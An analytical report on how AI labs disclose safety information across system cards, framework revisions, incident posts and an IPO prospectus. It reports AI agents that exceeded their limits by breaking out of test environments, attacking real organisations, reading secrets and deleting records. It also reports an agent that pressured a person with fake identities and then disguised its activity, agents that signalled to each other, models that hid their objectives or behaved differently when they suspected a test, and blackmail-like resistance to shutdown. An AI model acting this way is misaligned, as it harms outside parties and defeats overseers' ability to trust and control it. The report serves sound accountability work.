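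Legal obligations are another reason to divide risk information. Anthropic covers its obligations in California and the European Union in the compliance framework, which keeps its scaling policy shorter but gives "catastrophic risk" two meanings. In the policy, the phrase has its ordinary sense, roughly a threat to human existence or to the stability of global systems. California's law defines it with specific thresholds, which Anthropic addresses separately. Someone who compares the two documents may mistake the difference in definitions for a change in the company's position.

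The documents have different readers, which could justify some of the division, particularly between launch posts and system cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements such as solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, which customers probably do want to know about first. It covers safety in a paragraph of the introduction and in a later section, just before the one on availability. The launch post for Fable 5 described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. A short post has to leave out most of the detail, so it is fairer to judge it by whether it includes the most important bad results.

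How companies are organised may also play a part. Mamirov and colleagues argue that engineers, safety researchers and communications staff work separately and have different priorities, and that there is no authoritative standard for what to publish in which format. They also think companies rushing to release models treat documentation as secondary. These explanations are plausible, but Mamirov and colleagues did not test them.

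Security can justify the redactions, but it does not explain why a published threshold and a published test result are in different documents.

The system card for Fable 5.1 also has a lot of bad news near the front, where a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to put it. In the first few pages, Anthropic says that it has raised its rating of alignment risk, that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and may be harder to monitor, and that the model exploited a weakness in a test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic is also more definite about known weapons in the summary than in the detailed discussion. On page 2, it judges that the model has the dangerous ability, while on page 15 it says that it is difficult to be fully confident. But this is one card, from the lab with the best grade for information sharing, so it is weak evidence about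 the other four labs.

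## Do labs delay, omit or quietly change safety documents?

To use a system card together with a safety framework, readers need both documents when the model is released, and they need to know whether the lab has changed the framework since they last read it. Labs have sometimes released models without one or both documents, and have sometimes changed their frameworks without telling readers.

### Late and missing system cards

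Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the U.S. government and at international summits. Google published the card on April 16, which was 22 days after the model's release. The card was six pages long, and an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune called its safety information "meager".

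Google explained that the model was not finished. Gülen (2025) noted in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon". In April, a reader who wanted the full account therefore needed at least three documents, two of which did not exist yet. Google published the technical report in June.

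In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The company told Fortune (2025) that it was meeting its public commitments, including those it made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. It is fair to postpone a final report until a model is finished, but a lab should still publish something once people are using the model, because they can misuse an experimental model too.

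OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". The next day, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The two statements are consistent, but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier. In May it published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page, on subjects such as harmful content and false statements.

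xAI took longest. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and the model card is dated August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which did not explain why the results were still private.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the labs published their safety documents on time in 2026. No indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index covers whether a system card came out on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives a date for each card, but many are the dates of the latest update. Seven cards for its Gemma models are all dated February 25, 2025, although Google released those models at different times.

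In one small example of delay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and published its sabotage report on the model on February 10. California's law on risk summaries now gives labs a stronger reason to publish on time. To find out whether the law has worked, a researcher would have to compare each model's release date with the date of the earliest archived copy of its card.

### What OpenAI left off its list of changes

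OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on April 15, 2025. In the first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI had promised to test "fine-tuned versions" of its models for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning is extra training for a particular purpose, and an attacker could use it to bring out abilities that a model does not normally show. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI mentions fine-tuning for these tests only as an example of what it would do "if the weights will be released", meaning if outsiders could download the model.

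An appendix lists 12 key changes, but not this one. In the closest entry, OpenAI says it is giving "more detail" on how it will draw out a model's full abilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune. But Adler was also "overall happy" with the update, which OpenAI did not have to publish. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the appendix because it was incomplete.

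Comparing the two versions confirms that warning. The table shows eight of the changes and whether OpenAI mentioned each one in its announcement or in the appendix.

| Change | Effect on the commitment | In the announcement | In the list of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Stronger | Yes | Yes |
| Staff can report breaches of the framework, and OpenAI will investigate | Stronger | No | No |
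| Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Weaker | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Weaker | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly safety drills are no longer a priority | Weaker | No | Yes |
| Testing of fine-tuned versions is no longer a general rule | Weaker | No | No |
| Tests no longer have to follow every doubling of effective computing power | Weaker | No | No |
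| Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it is warranted replaces independent audits of test results | Weaker | No | No |

OpenAI announced the two weakened commitments most likely to cause controversy but left out three that were more technical. It also left out an improvement, the new duty to investigate staff reports. This looks more like a list for general readers than an attempt to hide the worst news, but anyone who relied on it would have missed the same changes either way.

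Some of the omissions also matter less than they seem to. OpenAI explains in the announcement that it can now improve models without major new training runs, so a doubling of computing power is no longer a very good signal that new tests are needed. Starting to let customers fine-tune an existing model can still trigger a new assessment under the new framework. But neither point explains why the company didn't list the changes.

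### Anthropic's smaller revisions

Anthropic makes its revisions easier to check by keeping past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on a public web page, some with a marked-up copy that shows every edit. It summarises the changes both on that page and in a log at the end of the policy, but the two summaries do not always match.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each new "AI Safety Level", a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, before reaching the level below. In March 2025, it dropped a version of this promise. In its revision log, Anthropic says it has "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. On the web page, the entry for the same revision covers only the replacement, a general promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

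In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) pointed out that the company had not kept an earlier promise to define level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the current one did have thresholds for level 4. Lovely answered that these lacked the detailed warning tests in the original promise, but corrected the article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the web page, discussed the change. The information was therefore public, but a journalist looking for it missed it at first.

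Eight days before that release, Anthropic had amended a footnote about level 3 security. The original footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the threats Anthropic had to defend against. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on a few employees stealing the model. Critics noticed the change within about nine days and objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic published a separate report on the level 3 safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

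### The move to version 3.0

Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026. It had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

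Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all relevant competitors can make such an argument but Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. Its existing safeguards stayed in place.

The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. According to GovAI, a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That change is missing from the log too, though Anthropic says there that the log describes only the most notable changes.

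Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly in a blog post the same day, and an executive discussed the reasons with TIME. Semafor summed up the news as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but the word "pause" does not appear in Anthropic's post. The company instead writes about "more realistic unilateral commitments" and gives the new risk reports and safety roadmap their own headings. Anthropic is more direct in the policy itself, saying on the first page of text that the old version required acceptable risk whatever other companies did, and that this has changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct still in a separate post that GovAI quotes, calling the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change".

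Other changes got less attention. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without mentioning it in the post or explaining it in the policy. It also dropped the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and kept only a higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a misaligned model. Only two weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it was getting hard to show that its models were below this threshold. However, its sabotage report and new risk reports cover some of what the written case would have covered.

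The log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and links to the blog post for a summary. Anthropic's web page offers marked-up copies for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0. Readers therefore had to compare the old and new policies themselves, although a marked-up copy would not have helped much because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite.

Commentators disagreed about the substance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit the constraints than to keep a promise it would not honour, but they also criticised it for letting people believe the promise was binding.

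### Who watches for edits

Most of these discoveries came from a few people who read the documents closely. Zach Stein-Perlman, for example, compared OpenAI's old and new frameworks in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published the day the new one came out. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, monitors AI companies more systematically and tracks changes to their policies in a section called Watchtower.

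Software can detect edits faster than people. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, covers OpenAI's framework and sends alerts the day a document changes. It recorded 27 changes across OpenAI's documents in one 30-day period. With that many edits, the hard part is deciding which ones matter, and that still takes someone who understands the policy.

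Archives help when a company takes down an old version. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, has a plain-text copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework, with a warning that its copies may leave out footnotes and tables. That would be a serious loss, because Anthropic put its exception for rivals and its rule on insiders in footnotes, and OpenAI's 2023 risk thresholds were in tables.

Readers can also get a policy changed. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, some readers pointed out that the threshold for automated research was ambiguous. Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 about five weeks later and, on its web page, credited readers' comments for the change.

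### Do labs announce weaker commitments less prominently?

One test from the accounting research is whether a company gives bad news less prominence than good news of equal weight. In these cases the answer is a qualified yes. Anthropic gave its level 3 safeguards a full report and the narrower security rule a short note, although the two weren't of equal weight, since an entire set of safeguards is bigger news than the change to the rule. Its web page also mentioned a new promise but not the one it replaced. OpenAI left three of the six weakened commitments in the table out of both its announcement and its list.

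The labs disclosed all of their largest retreats from the start. OpenAI included its clause about rivals in its announcement, and Anthropic said in its post on version 3.0 that parts of its original strategy had not worked. In October 2024, Anthropic also listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In the same update, it disclosed that it was extending the interval between tests from three months to six. A company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to volunteer this. The softer wording of the version 3.0 post is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit criticism, but it affected the tone of the news more than whether people heard it.

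The pattern may be weaker than it looks from these cases, because critics and journalists look for broken promises and have less reason to report unannounced improvements. Suppose labs strengthened 50 commitments and weakened 50, and failed to announce ten changes of each kind. Critics who searched only for weakened commitments would find ten unannounced changes and miss the ten unannounced improvements, even though the labs had treated both kinds of change alike.

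The sample is also tiny, with one revision from OpenAI and a handful from Anthropic, whose edits are easiest to check. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. A fairer test would list every change all four companies made to their policies. People who did not know how each change was announced would then judge whether it made the policy stronger or weaker.

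## Could a reader reconstruct one safety incident from the published record?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. To learn what happened, a reader needs at least two of the company's posts, published about six weeks apart. In the second, Anthropic withdrew the main conclusion of the first. The reader would need several more documents to learn how the events changed Anthropic's risk rating and how one of the models behaved in a test run by someone else.

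In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected, and they attacked real organisations.

### Three disclosures in two weeks

OpenAI (2026) was the first to disclose an incident of its own. On July 21, it identified its models as the cause of an intrusion that Hugging Face had reported a week earlier. It said the models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and within three days it faced growing calls for more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

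OpenAI added updates at the top of the same page. On July 28, it disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI published the most complete description in August, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The July post included neither that number nor the early warning signs.

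OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on July 23. Anthropic found three incidents the next day and reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. An internal research model had broken into another company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic credited OpenAI's report, promised to publish a transcript and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. It also mentioned the Mythos 5 system card, but only for the security tests listed there.

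Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It thought the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. But the post also reported that Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. Anthropic added that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths the model went to, that this was no longer an exercise. A careful reader could therefore have doubted Anthropic's conclusion from the post alone.

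The post was easy to find. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered it the same day, and Willison's blog post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) immediately connected it with OpenAI's incident. People who relied on the press could still be misinformed, for reasons unrelated to the post's placement. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of theft or exposure of sensitive information, although Anthropic had described both the database and stolen login details.

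On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published an *Incident Report* on its own security tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose.

In the most serious sequence, an agent invented online identities to pressure someone into accepting harmful code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI mentioned the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in its report and put further details in a separate technical report, which Out-Law says is 35 pages long.

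### How Anthropic's explanation changed

The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk in the August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the report's reason, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The Opus 5 system card, which relied partly on the old rating, came out on the day Anthropic found the three incidents.

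Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, revised the company's explanation, attributing the incident to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in whatever way let them keep treating it as a simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Most of the post was about new monitoring, stricter isolation of tests and efforts to remove flawed training exercises. It also referred to Anthropic's July post, AISI's report and the August risk report.

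It still counted three incidents of its own. During August, however, Anthropic had discovered that its first search missed some transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic has given only the month in which it discovered the missed transcripts and no date for the incident itself, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic already knew of the fourth incident on August 31.

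Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed this case on September 9 and linked to the July post and AISI's report. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator control of an outside system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four.

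In the same post, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5, piece by piece, what the model saw during the incident. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence at only about 1% of its steps. Stronger evidence that the system was real did little to change what the model did next, though it usually stopped when told outright that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, and that the company had relied too much in July on what the models said they believed.

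The most encouraging result from July also looked weaker. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target, but when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also disclosed for the first time that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and that its own pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The admission about the checks is in the introduction, but another appears much further down. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises designed to teach it to respect boundaries. It chose the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version had scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed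 to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

This is the best candidate in these documents for bad news in an inconspicuous place. In the introduction, Anthropic says of its search for causes only that it found no single root cause and that better training may explain why newer models improved. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the post the next day without mentioning the training mistake or the withdrawn explanation, though it is only one article and is mostly about the fourth case. Anthropic could also have left the mistake out completely, and few outsiders could have discovered it.

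In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on the company's broader plans for METR. Four days later, METR published a review that a reader could easily mistake for the result of the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) instead assessed part of the August risk report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says there were no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

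### Had earlier system cards given a warning?

In the August 31 post, Anthropic said it had described both alignment problems "in previous system cards", but didn't name the cards. Nine days later it gave two examples. Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business, after earlier calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details in a way Anthropic considered reckless. By then Anthropic was calling the first problem "biased reasoning" instead of "motivated reasoning", which makes the problem harder to trace through the documents with a text search.

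The price-fixing example shows a model justifying something it had called wrong, but it gave readers little reason to infer that a related model might attack outside organisations. The search for login details is closer to what happened. Claw Times, an obscure site whose summary deserves some caution, reported that the 244-page Mythos Preview card also described early versions leaving secure test environments without permission. If so, a careful reader in April could have expected a model to cross a boundary during testing.

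That reader still could not have known that some of the tests were connected to the internet, because neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew. Anthropic also had far more evidence than any reader, and it says it was not tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents. Readers could have learned of a tendency from the cards, but hardly how much harm it might cause. In September, Anthropic described the behaviour in the cards as "milder forms" of what had happened.

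The cards for the models involved could not supply the missing information either. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card in February, after the January incident, but did not find the incident until at least August. The research model was never meant for general release, so a reader had no reason to expect a card for it. In these cases the problem was that Anthropic had not examined its test records well enough.

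### The version for investors

The October 26 prospectus came almost seven weeks after the September post. The risk factors begin on page 26 of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company can still amend before it sells any shares. The table compares the three posts with Mills's account of the filing.

| | July 30 post | August 31 post | September 9 post | Prospectus, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
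| Anthropic's own cases | Three | Three | Four | Four models |
| Main explanation | Operational failure | Operational failure and two alignment problems | Two alignment problems, exposed by a set-up error | Not mentioned |
| AISI's case | Not yet public | Mentioned | Mentioned, but not analysed | Not mentioned |
| Deleted records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Disclosed | Not mentioned |
| Checks before release gave no warning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Disclosed | Not mentioned |

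The last column comes from a short news article, so a gap there does not prove the filing omits something. The number of cases at least matches the September post.

The accounts of severity are harder to reconcile. Mills describes one incident, in which a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read an individual's personal information. This matches the Opus 4.6 case, which worried Anthropic less than the other three, partly because the model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task. In September the company was most concerned about Mythos 5. Mills may have picked the incident from several examples in the filing. If Anthropic chose it as the main example, it gave investors one of the milder cases. Greater legal exposure would not obviously explain that choice, since Opus 4.7 had taken data about many more people.

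According to Mills, Anthropic also told investors that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. It had reached the same conclusion in September, but had then also called the incidents serious and more severe than anything it had previously reported in its system cards. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it treated alignment issues mostly "as prosaic" and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". This judgement covers the whole filing, but it fits the difference in tone between the two accounts.

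Readers also need another document to interpret the statement about oversight, even though it is true. Anthropic's finding covers only its own four cases. Anthropic said in the September post that it had not yet assessed AISI's case, in which an agent edited its activity to look harmless and most of the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5. If the prospectus omits that case, investors who read the reassurance there won't learn that a government tester saw less reassuring behavior from one of the same models.

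### Openness and fragmentation

The case that Anthropic concealed the incidents is weak. The two affected organisations it reached before July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, so the company could probably have kept quiet. It published six days after finding the first three incidents. It later volunteered a fourth, published the Mythos 5 transcript and overturned an explanation that had been convenient for it. By contrast, independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that agents had used a German wiki as a message board, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were involved, according to Muncaster.

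However, Anthropic's early errors favoured Anthropic. It ended its July post by listing four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that the failure was mainly operational and that its newest model had stopped by itself. The September analysis contradicted the first claim and greatly weakened the second. Anthropic says it limited its early analysis so it could disclose quickly, which is plausible. It had also marked its July account as provisional and called for more testing before anyone drew firm conclusions from the newest model's behaviour.

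Publishing early and correcting later was probably better than waiting six weeks for a complete report, but readers then need a way to get from the old account to the new one. The later posts link back to the earlier ones, so someone who starts with the September post can find most of the record, while starting with the July post is harder. Anthropic promised to update the July post if any details changed. A copy of that page already lists the August 31 post under related content, but the only update it notes is a corrected test name. The page therefore linked to the revised explanation without indicating that readers needed it. OpenAI made this easier by adding dated updates at the top of its original post, although it also put its full account in a separate report.

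Neither company had a settled format to follow. In a statement quoted by Muncaster, OpenAI said that the AI community does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment found during training, testing and use. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process, with criteria for what to publish beyond its system cards and when to publish it. That could make disclosures more predictable, but it will also give readers another series of documents to follow.

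## Do AI labs tell investors the same thing they tell the public?

Anthropic's prospectus covers most of the dangers the company describes elsewhere, including human extinction. But it gives less information about how likely those dangers are and who at Anthropic believes in them, and it mostly discusses damage to the company rather than to other people. Other labs are harder to judge because none has yet published both a prospectus mainly about AI and detailed safety documents.

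The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing take up 69,800 of its 240,000 words, or about 30%, according to Chakravorti's (2026) opinion article for Fortune, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. An investor reading 250 words a minute would need more than four and a half hours to read them. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that doesn't warn about extinction, came second in the word counts that Mills published, with 50,400. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

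### Three topics side by side

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly and largely agreed about the danger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), an article for the local news site SFist, reproduces both posts. The table compares the prospectus, as reporters have quoted it, with Hubinger's reply and Anthropic's August risk report.

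| Topic | In the prospectus | Elsewhere | Whose view the prospectus gives | Who would suffer, in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Without appropriate safeguards, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Hubinger: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | People inside Anthropic, plus outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry | Humanity |
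| Misaligned behaviour | Models at work inside Anthropic could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models" | Risk report: expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Measuring alignment | Anthropic's ability to do this "may decline" | Risk report: models' awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe" | Anthropic's | Anthropic |

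ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the filing's sentence about extinction, which begins "Concerns have been raised". Anthropic lists its own organisation first among the sources of these concerns, but doesn't say how many of its staff share them, how senior those people are or how likely they think extinction is. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. None of the reporters who covered the filing quoted a probability from it.

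Anthropic is more willing to state its own view of the benefits. In another passage that ABC News quotes, it writes "we believe" that AI will transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did. In a June blog post about the danger that people could lose control of AI, it also wrote, "We believe it would be good for the world" if labs were able to slow down or pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But that statement is an opinion about policy and doesn't commit the company to a view of how likely a disaster is.

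The extinction sentence also makes the danger conditional on companies building and running advanced AI without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures", so an investor might assume that such safeguards exist. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to find one. Anthropic admits part of this elsewhere in the filing. It warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Ortutay reports, and concedes that its present safeguards are incomplete. An investor has to connect these passages to see that appropriate safeguards may be impossible to put in place.

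The prospectus is fairly specific about misaligned behaviour. It says that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work. According to Mills, the company also admits that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

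In the August risk report, Anthropic treats the same kind of behaviour inside the company as a possible route to catastrophe and argues at length about whether its precautions would stop it. The prospectus passage that Nolan quotes describes harm only to the company's own research, systems and controls. The investors' version is also gloomier in one respect, because it lists what could go wrong without the risk report's reassurances, such as Anthropic's judgement that severe misalignment running undetected through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The quoted passages don't mention that the overall rating of misalignment risk had gone up in August, or that it was still "low".

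One sentence about safeguards in Anthropic's filing is weaker than what the company had already told the public. ABC News quotes Anthropic as telling investors that people have got round its safeguards and may do so again, or that the safeguards "may fail to operate as intended". This wording presents the second kind of failure as only a possibility. Yet in August, Anthropic had disclosed that its filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors, as The Next Web reported. The company may describe that lapse elsewhere in the filing, but someone who reads only this sentence would think its safeguards had not yet failed to operate as intended.

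In its prospectus, Anthropic is most candid about measuring alignment. It tells investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Its technical documents add figures. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published two weeks after the filing, includes a measure of how often the model treated a test as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post.

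But cheema complains that the card has little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audits are too optimistic, but readers can't tell from the card by how much. Readers of the card know more than investors about how often the problem occurs, but hardly more about how much it matters.

### Is the filing consistent with Hubinger's statement?

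The filing is literally consistent with Hubinger's statement. Hubinger works at Anthropic and has raised a concern, and Anthropic tells investors that people within its organisation have raised concerns.

Hubinger's estimate doesn't contradict the company's low risk ratings either, because the ratings cover today's models and the estimate covers the next ten years. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and is worried about what more capable ones could do, especially if they begin to improve themselves. Hubinger was also an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models in use that summer. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, and Hubinger's reasoning implies less than that now and more later.

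Unlike the public, investors get no probability of extinction and no timescale. Whether they need either depends on whether it is material to their decisions. Extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so its probability is a poor reason to buy one company's shares instead of another's. By that logic, the loss of a big customer could matter more to an investor, because it affects one company in particular.

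This argument is less convincing for outcomes short of extinction. If Anthropic's leaders think disaster is fairly likely, an investor should probably also expect more accidents, stricter regulation and perhaps a forced pause, all of which would hurt an AI company more than most others. Anthropic itself warns that a serious incident at any frontier lab could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Ortutay reports. The estimates also matter because a chief executive who sees at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe might hold back a profitable model.

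Coxon makes a more serious accusation, that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If so, the prospectus and the safety documents could agree and still both understate what insiders believe. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", but went on to confirm only that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and didn't mention any softening for the press. Amodei's public estimate starts at the figure Hubinger gave as a minimum, so at least one executive has not kept an alarming number private.

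### Candid, toned down or aimed at the wrong people?

Mills, in Axios, called the filing "unusually candid", which is a reasonable description. Besides warning about extinction and blackmail, Anthropic acknowledges a central conflict in its business. Its success depends on developing the most capable models, but their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also tells potential shareholders, as few companies do, that it may lose the ability to supervise its product, because models could do so much work on their own that human reviewers can't keep up.

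Mowshowitz read the same document and complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mowshowitz argued that the company wants credit for a grand mission but also wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". The complaint about the passive voice is correct, though Anthropic does name its own staff among the people who are worried.

Mills and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they compare the filing with different things. The filing is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. But it is tame compared with Anthropic's own system cards, which Mowshowitz reviews regularly. An investor who has never read a system card will probably come away more alarmed, while someone who reads them all may wonder why the filing gives so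 little detail.

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic counts harms only as possible costs to itself. Its filing describes job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as threats to the company. It also lists Anthropic's public statements about risk as a threat, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

Most but not all of the quoted passages fit this description. The extinction sentence is about humanity. Anthropic also writes that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that "harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order", as Nolan reports.

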